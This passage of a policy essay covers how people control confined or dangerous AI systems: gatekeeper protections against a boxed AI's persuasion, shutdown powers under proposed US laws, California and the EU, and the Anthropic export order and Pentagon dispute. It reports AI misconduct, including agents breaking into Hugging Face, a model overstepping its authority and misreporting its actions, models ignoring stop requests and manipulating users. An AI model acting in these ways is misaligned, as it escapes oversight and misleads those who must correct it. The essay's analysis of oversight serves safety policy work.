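An employer can pressure a gatekeeper even if the AI does not. A manager may have promised a launch date, and customers may threaten to move to a competitor. The company may accept more risk than the public would, and it pays the gatekeeper's salary. Training staff to recognise manipulation doesn't address this pressure, because the manager may argue openly.

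Customers can be attached to a system too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o. Many users complained, some because they regarded the model as a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The case shows how quickly a company can reverse a decision to switch off a model when enough customers object, although it did not involve a dangerous, confined system.

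### Protecting the gatekeeper

The simplest protection is to limit what the gatekeeper reads. When the AI was restricted to short, slow messages, it lost its advantage over expert debaters but still persuaded people about as well as the coached debaters did. A stricter limit would allow the AI to send only numbers or a choice from a fixed list, which leaves little room for it to argue or build a relationship with the gatekeeper.

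Filtering out manipulative language is less promising, because a filter could remove every appeal to fear or guilt and still leave the most effective argument in place. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied 10,101 people in three countries. In the policy conversations they analysed, the model used manipulative tactics such as these in 30 percent of its replies when they told it to, and in 9 percent when they gave it only a covert goal. But telling the model to manipulate did not reliably make it more persuasive, and using such tactics more often did not consistently predict success.

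A second AI can advise the gatekeeper instead. Wachowiak and colleagues added a "warden", a weaker model that read the conversation and privately warned the user of possible manipulation. This cut the hidden-goal AI's success rate from 65 to 30 percent, but it also made people about 9 percentage points less likely to accept good advice from honest assistants. The warden is worth adding, but a 30 percent success rate is still far too high for a decision that could be catastrophic.

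Rotating staff gives each person less time to become attached to the system or to receive threats and offers, but it also gives the system more people to persuade or pressure. Suppose 2 percent of staff would give in after long contact. The chance that a single permanent gatekeeper would give in is then 2 percent. If 20 people take turns and each still has long contact, the chance that at least one would give in is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. Rotation therefore helps only if shifts are short enough to greatly reduce each person's risk of giving in.

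Tuxedage advises gatekeepers to decide beforehand not to open the box under any circumstances. This works in a game, where the gatekeeper loses nothing by refusing. A real gatekeeper who would always refuse is unnecessary, because the box could be sealed permanently. It is more practical to fix the release criteria in advance and base them on tests that other people run and the AI cannot influence. The gatekeeper then only has to check whether the system has passed, and should treat a brilliant argument for an exception as a reason for suspicion. Fixed criteria can still be wrong, and an employer under pressure can rewrite them, so changing them should take longer than a conversation.

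An organisation can also take away the gatekeeper's power to release the system alone. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* said they would respond to a real AI's argument by thinking about it overnight and asking other people, which the game forbids. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers in 2002. How much safer several people are than one depends on how independent their judgements are. Even with a single decision-maker, the organisation can give the sole power to release the AI to someone who never talks to it. The AI would then have to persuade the person it talks to well enough for that person to persuade the decision-maker.

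All these restrictions make the system less useful. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) describes a hypothetical AI sent by an alien civilisation and run in a box on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it, and notes that running it would bring no benefit unless people talked to it. The AI could also affect the world without leaving the box. If it supplied a design for a cancer treatment that nobody understood, people would have to either refuse the treatment or trust the AI and build it.

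Restricting what a boxed AI can tell people limits its usefulness least when they can check its answers without trusting it. Software can verify a formal mathematical proof, so the AI could do valuable mathematics without anyone reading text that might persuade them. The same restriction would make it much less useful for advice on medicine or public policy, because people would need to read its reasons before acting on the advice.

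## Who has the authority to stop or block an AI system?

Even if a gatekeeper resists every argument an AI system makes, a manager may overrule the decision. In the United States, developers still largely decide whether to halt a training run, end a test or withhold a model. Several lawmakers want public officials to have that power too. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Measure | Standing | Who could stop or block a system |
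|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules for research and release | Mostly voluntary | OpenAI's staff, management and board |
| US review of models before release | Voluntary | Nobody outside the company |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 or later | The person overseeing a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission |
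| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | The US Secretary of Homeland Security |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | A new regulator in the US Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A new regulator in the US Commerce Department |
| California's November recommendations | Proposed, not yet a bill | State officials |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer |
| UK data-centre amendment | Rejected in 2026 | The government |

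### Stopping work inside a company

Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has worked on its tools for stopping its agents. In November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page announced Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a research model can keep producing output for at most 35 seconds after an instruction to stop. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

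Those 35 seconds start when somebody gives the instruction. Under OpenAI's 30-minute procedure, that may be an hour after the first sign of danger. Faster tools can do little more to shorten the delay in cases that still wait for a person.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run without this documentation would stay stopped, a fail-safe default. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. Unless outsiders review the documentation, the company that wants to continue the run will also decide whether its own argument is good enough.

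Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations on releases and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it also made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, under which a committee of the board can halt a release that the company's own rules would allow. These commitments give the committee's veto some outside backing but do not give the veto to anyone outside the company.

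### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI used its authority over releases to cancel the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to GPT-6 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report on 28 September. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for its hacking ability, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the rating requires stronger safeguards.

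Saachi Jain, head of safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that one tested whether the model stayed within its authority and the other tested how it reported its own actions. A model that is weak on both is particularly hard to supervise because it is more likely to overstep and less likely to report doing so.

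In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision. The news came just before the company's annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. So a company can refuse to release a product even when doing so is expensive and embarrassing.

Jackson nevertheless finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. Competitors that are behind have strong reasons to release their models anyway. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally, and when its agents accessed Australian government medical data, it apparently did not tell officials for weeks. A reader replied that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. That is a reason for the company to keep its right to refuse. It could keep that right under an outside gatekeeper, but it would also need the gatekeeper's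 approval to release a model.

OpenAI's standard for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra also deserves scrutiny, because the model failed by comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale. The same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect the simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The institute could not take the model off the market.

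Outsiders have since gained more access. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Evaluators can make a problem harder to ignore, but that is weaker than being able to block a release.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

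The most direct attempt to give a US official a stopping power is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives dates its introduction to 23 July 2026. The bill would cover a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at cloud prices.
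- It makes that technology available to third parties, for example through a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. A developer that built an extremely capable model but had no customers would therefore fall outside it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update the definitions every year and could presumably close that gap.

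Covered companies would have to be able to take measures ranging from suspending a single account to shutting down the whole system. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) adds throttling to the list, but the bill would only require the Secretary to consider mandating graded measures such as throttling, disabling one capability or reverting to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

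The binding rules would be due within 90 days of the law's passage, but the agency's voluntary standards for shutting down a system would be due within 180. Companies could therefore be legally required to have a kill switch three months before the government published its advice on what makes a good one.

Lieu acknowledges that the bill would not affect open-weight models. Better drafting would not change this, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

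### When the Secretary could give an order

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The draft that Lieu submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
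- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, meaning adversarial testing in a controlled environment, or "other structured testing".

The list of covered incidents is broad in some ways and narrow in others. An agent that sends an email its user never wanted has arguably pursued an unintended goal, a category that requires no minimum harm. Biyani and colleagues also found that agents sometimes ignore requests to stop. If officials treated even a fraction of those failures as interference, they could find a covered incident on most working days. The main restraint would then be the requirement that any order be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

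However, the Secretary can use this power only after an incident has occurred. Even excellent evidence that a model was about to do something catastrophic would not be enough. The bill mentions "credible risk" only in the passage about which graded measures companies might have to build. In practice, the loss-of-control category might be broad enough to make up for this, because a system that is about to cause a disaster will often have misbehaved in some smaller way first.

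Under the bill, only the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means. Keeping the weights makes a shutdown reversible, so a mistaken order would do less harm. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not specify what a company must show before it can restart.

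### Fines and appeals

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The petition would not suspend the order, so the system would stay off while the Secretary considered it. The Secretary would have five days to answer, so a decision could come as late as a week after the order. If the Secretary did not answer, the petition would count as refused. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of receiving it.

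Under this arrangement, the Secretary's inaction favours safety only after the Secretary has issued an order. The system then stays stopped if the Secretary fails to answer the petition, but without an order it keeps running.

Breaking the rules in general could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and violating an emergency order up to $20 million a day. Whether the larger figure would deter anyone depends on the company's size. At the minimum covered revenue of $500 million a year, the technology earns

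$500 million / 365 ≈ $1.4 million a day,

so the maximum fine is about fifteen times what the company would lose by stopping. The two amounts are equal when annual revenue reaches

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion.

A company with revenue above that level, as the largest developers have, would lose more by obeying than by paying the fine if the shutdown stopped all its revenue. The actual incentive to disobey is somewhat weaker, because subscribers would not all cancel at once and the company would save computing costs while its system was off. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and defying a court is riskier than paying a regulator's fine. Still, setting the fine as a share of revenue would avoid the problem.

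### Would the bill have reached the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu presents the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to pass the bill quickly, but the draft was apparently not a response to it. The draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in. That may explain why the bill fits the incident awkwardly.

OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered company, because it sells access to expensive models and earns far more than $500 million from them. The bill also seems to cover models that OpenAI has not released, although this is less clear and a company could contest it. The duty to be able to stop inference extends to any covered technology "of such covered entity", and that phrase does not require the model to be on sale. However, the definition of covered technology could be read as including only technology that outsiders can use, which would exclude an unreleased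 model.

The exclusion for testing is the bigger obstacle. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* places the attack "during internal cybersecurity evaluations", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that everything its agents did was part of structured testing. The government could answer that a test ends where the controlled environment ends, and that Hugging Face's working systems were never part of that environment. The government's argument is stronger, at least for the break-in. Because a petition does not suspend an order, OpenAI would have had to stop before arguing its case.

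The exclusion would do more damage in the period before the attack. When OpenAI's responders found agents using an improvised message board on 27 June, nobody yet knew that the agents would attack another company. That activity could pass as something that happened during a test much more easily than the attack could. The bill might therefore apply to the attack but not to the earlier warnings, which were the only things that could have led anyone to prevent it.

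Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If officials had counted the message board as a covered incident anyway, a report on the 27 June discovery would have been due on 12 July, one day before Hugging Face cut off the last of the agents. If the 15 days had started only on 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the runs, the report would have been due on 3 August.

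Part of this is easy to fix. Congress could end the exclusion as soon as a system leaves its test environment or communicates in ways its operator has forbidden, and it could shorten the deadline. Other problems would remain, including the Secretary's dependence on a company to recognise what it was seeing, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June.

The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, and its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it.

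### California's return to the kill switch

Two years earlier, California's legislature had voted for SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. The shutdown would have had to cover training itself and every copy under the developer's control. OpenAI would probably not have met that standard, since it took ten days in July 2026 to find and stop the last version of the model involved in its incident.

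California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have a kill switch but given no state official the authority to use it, though the attorney general could have gone to court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. R Street Institute's *California’s AI contradiction* quotes his view that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science", and his objection to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" regardless of where a system was used.

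The summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic provided new evidence. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how California might require a kill switch after all (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and the design of legal systems for AI. One idea before them was to place independent assessors permanently inside frontier companies.

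The recommendations appeared on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. Companies would have to develop shutdown procedures and have them verified, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors, which would give it power over research as well as products. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no similar power.

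According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This leaves the first decision to the company, whose engineers usually know more than any official about what a shutdown will break. The power would not have helped against the July attack, because OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible and so had not refused to act.

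The proposal on reporting might have helped more. It would cut California's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and widen the definition of an incident. Under those rules, a report on the message board would have reached the state on 29 June, more than a week before the attack. Officials would still have had to recognize its importance, but they would have been a second group looking at it, without a test schedule to keep.

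Companies generally choose and pay their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work continues. To make auditors more independent, the panel also suggested that state officials might assign them to companies, and that the state should be able to revoke an auditor's licence. An official deciding on a shutdown will rely heavily on auditors' reports, so these proposals may matter as much as the shutdown power itself.

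None of this is law yet. Newsom signed bills in September that set up a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification, but creating a power to order a shutdown would require new legislation. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### The European stop button

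The European Union's AI Act gives the power to stop a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, to the people who oversee its use. Under Article 14, the system's makers must provide a stop button and enable these people to understand the system's limits and disregard its output. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

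Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not prevent it. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the hidden defects despite a warning.

The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where applying it would be disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could cover much of the systems' use.

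The duties in Article 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery.

A less famous provision, Article 93, is already in force. It lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, a category that includes frontier models, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the maximum fine grows with the company's turnover, it avoids the problem with the American bill's $20 million limit.

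The Commission's power concerns the European market, so it is aimed at products, not at experiments on a developer's own servers in another country. Because it also works through requests, evidence and replies, it would suit a model that had proved dangerous over several weeks better than an agent that was in the middle of breaking into a company.

### Britain's refusal

In Britain, supporters of a kill switch proposed an amendment that would have let the government shut down data centres. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September that the government had rejected calls for such a switch. The main practical objection, reflected in the headline, is that the superintelligent systems likely to threaten Britain would come from the United States.

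The objection is right that the power has limited reach. Closing a data centre near London does not stop copies of a model in Virginia, and an agent running there can attack British companies over the internet. Every national power to stop AI systems has this limit, including the American one, which does not extend to servers in China.

This objection to the amendment is weaker as an argument against having any power to cut off data centres. A dangerous system might run in a British data centre, whoever built it. Cutting off the building is one of the few measures that need no help from the developer, who may be abroad, unwilling or unaware. The stronger objection is that a data centre has many tenants, so a mistaken shutdown could interrupt hospitals and banks that have nothing to do with the AI system. A government that wanted the power would need to know in advance what each building was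 running.

### Permission before release

All of these powers to stop an AI system depend on an official who is willing to use them. Requiring approval before release protects against an official's hesitation, but it also delays harmless models.

The United States has a process for reviewing AI models before release, but does not require government approval. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government measure their models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with access up to 30 days before a wider release. Taking part is voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could decline.

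Another limit is that a gatekeeper can block a model only for problems it tests for. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly overstepped its authority and misreported its actions, and a test of hacking ability would not necessarily reveal either problem. If OpenAI had submitted the model, it might have passed the government's review and failed the company's own.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would come close to requiring permission by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and neither would override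 stronger state laws. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028, when the newest models of 2026 will be old.

Release approval also comes late in a model's development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A gatekeeper at the last stage has no authority over the first two. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still at the research stage, so a release permit would not have stopped them. Evaluators inside the company might have stopped them if they had the authority to see the test and end it.

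Lieu compares his bill to crash testing for cars. He says the government does not slow down how companies build a model, but somebody must be able to shut it down if it has a dangerous flaw. The comparison would equally support a release permit, since regulators expect a car to be safe before anyone can buy it. It is less reassuring about the testing itself, because AI agents can leave a test environment and get into someone else's systems on their own, roughly as OpenAI's agents did in July.

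## What can go wrong when one person or body holds the control?

Lieu's bill would let a cabinet secretary shut down a frontier model. In June 2026, six weeks before he introduced it, another cabinet secretary, the US Commerce Secretary, had in effect done so with a letter that stopped two Anthropic models in an afternoon. Nobody outside the administration could check the evidence first. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had complained that Anthropic itself had too much control over a system the armed forces were using.

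### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its filtered public version, Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of the filters meant to stop people from using Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Sy and Hudgins of PBS report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on Friday.

*Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that officials then telephoned Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. They cited a national security concern but did not define it. Anthropic asked for more information. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to supply either model abroad or to any foreign national. Lutnick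 threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

### Was the danger real?

Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that the government feared intelligence services in countries like China and Russia would get hold of the models. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,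 to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort.

Anthropic disputes most of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities it had revealed as minor and already known. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations told the New York Times that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in two weeks of further tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same.

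The public evidence on this narrow point favours the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and had seen the Amazon paper, denied that it described a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Several of the newspaper's sources called a document from Amazon misleading because OpenAI's best public model had the same capabilities. Amazon declined to discuss the details.

The government's worry, however, went beyond this one technique. The model behind Fable 5's filters could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than almost any human expert, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a way to remove all of its safeguards. An official who learns that one filter has failed cannot know within hours whether the others will hold.

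Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The department has not published an evaluation that would settle the matter. Its review of Fable 5 before the order had found no significant concerns, according to the New York Times. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If Anthropic describes their view accurately, it is hard to see what evaluation justified the order.

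### Eighteen days without the models

The people who defend computer systems complained most. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the government that weekend. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that defenders had limited time to strengthen their systems before attackers learned to use frontier AI fully, and that the order shortened that time.

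The disruption could have been much worse. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have depended on it yet, and they could go back to an older Claude model. If the same order had come a year later, it might have stopped work in hospitals and banks.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers worldwide could use it again the next day.

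By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what had resolved the concern about foreign nationals, who could now use the model again.

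### Speed, evidence and review

The order came about four hours after the first telephone call, but lifting the controls took 18 days. The case leaves little doubt that the US government can quickly stop a commercial model, at least when the developer obeys. The available tool was crude, though, because an order about foreigners also cut off Americans.

A fast stop on weak evidence can be reasonable, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule is based on that idea. But OpenAI's staff can see the alert they have to judge, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond to a concern that nobody had explained. The letter also set no expiry date and no conditions for restarting.

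Lutnick did not need agreement from anyone outside the Commerce Department. He used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Kessler confirmed that such letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two House members from each party asked Lutnick what evidence he had, what would persuade him to restore access, and who would decide. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

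The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Rozenshtein, a law professor who supported Anthropic in its separate case against the Pentagon, considers the framework plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expresses more doubt. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Someone who uses a model over the internet also doesn't receive a copy of its weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

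Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models in the same way. But later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, which is evidence against this explanation. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks the order may have been a contested safety measure that used the wrong legal tool. Both explanations could be true, and it would have been easier to judge them if the order had included published reasons.

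The two sides disagree less about principle than their dispute suggests. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on releases, though he did not think more regulation necessarily meant more security. Trump set up a voluntary review on 2 June, but it has been less voluntary since the order. Kessler added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided it.

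### When a supplier holds the veto

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The military's terms allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

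The Pentagon's argument was about who makes military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials they appoint direct the armed forces, and voters cannot remove a software company's chief executive. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He objected that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets on its own, and that existing law did not foresee the surveillance that AI would make possible.

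Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The official justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model during a military operation.

Michael was concerned because he recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that the military would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of their limits. He was also concerned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei told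 the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

The California court then examined whether a supplier could in fact disable a model in service.

| Anthropic's means of control | Effect on a model the military is already using |
|---|---|
| Remote access | None. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or alter the model or shut it down |
| Training | The model may refuse some tasks, as it learned to before delivery |
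| Usage policy | A contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce |
| A new version | It may behave differently, but the military tests it before use |

Government lawyers did not contest the first row and backed away from the claim about secret access. On 27 August the court ruled the designation unlawful. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and noted that officials had kept negotiating with the company they portrayed as a saboteur. The Pentagon could still buy AI from other companies.

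A month later, Anthropic lost a parallel case under a different law in the D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The judges held, by two votes to one, that restrictions built into Claude could themselves be a supply-chain risk, regardless of Anthropic's good intentions. They noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic's lack of a remote kill switch did not change the outcome, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour with each new version and the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, rather than for its views.

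Judge Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deception and sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court probably would.

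The courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology. Anthropic could not switch off a deployed military model, but it did influence which tasks the model would carry out. That influence is a reliability problem for the Pentagon. Anyone who hopes a developer could halt a military AI that had gone wrong has the opposite problem, which is that the developer has too little control because only the military can switch the model off.

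### A developer chooses who gets Mythos

Anthropic had already acted as a gatekeeper that spring. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations an earlier Mythos model for defensive security work. The aim was to let defenders find and fix their vulnerabilities before criminals had a comparable model. Anthropic briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company used the model, and by early June it had given more than 150 organisations access.

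This was probably safer than an immediate public release, but it let a private company decide whose computers got the best protection first. A small hospital or a foreign water company outside the programme had no right to apply and nobody to appeal to. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the choice, because the organisations it admitted were potential customers.

The government's order moved that choice from Anthropic to Lutnick. When Mythos 5 returned, he decided who was on the list, and the programme's foreign partners were still waiting at the end of June. In theory, more people could hold Lutnick to account than could hold Anthropic to account, but a hospital left off his list had no clearer right of appeal than one left off Anthropic's.

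### How single controllers fail

Controllers can fail by being **absent or incapacitated**. The US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in March 1981, FBI agents took his clothes as evidence, along with the card he needed to identify himself when giving such an order. Aides drafted papers to transfer his powers to the vice president, but nobody signed them. If the person with the kill switch for a dangerous AI system were unconscious, the system would keep running. An urgent repair could also be delayed if the gatekeeper who had to approve it were unconscious.

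**Errors** are more dangerous when one person can act without anyone else's agreement. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a ballistic missile warning to phones across the state. The employee could send the alert alone, but the agency had no prepared message for withdrawing it, and the correction took 38 minutes.

A controller with a **conflict of interest** has another reason to prefer one answer. The US Minerals Management Service inspected offshore oil rigs for safety and collected billions of dollars a year from the companies that ran them, so stopping a rig reduced the agency's collections. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010, the government split these jobs between separate agencies.

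The same agency had a problem with **capture**, in which controllers come to serve the people they are supposed to control. The Interior Department's inspector general found that some inspectors in Louisiana had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. An AI regulator's best technical staff would face a similar temptation, because they could earn far more at the companies whose models they assess.

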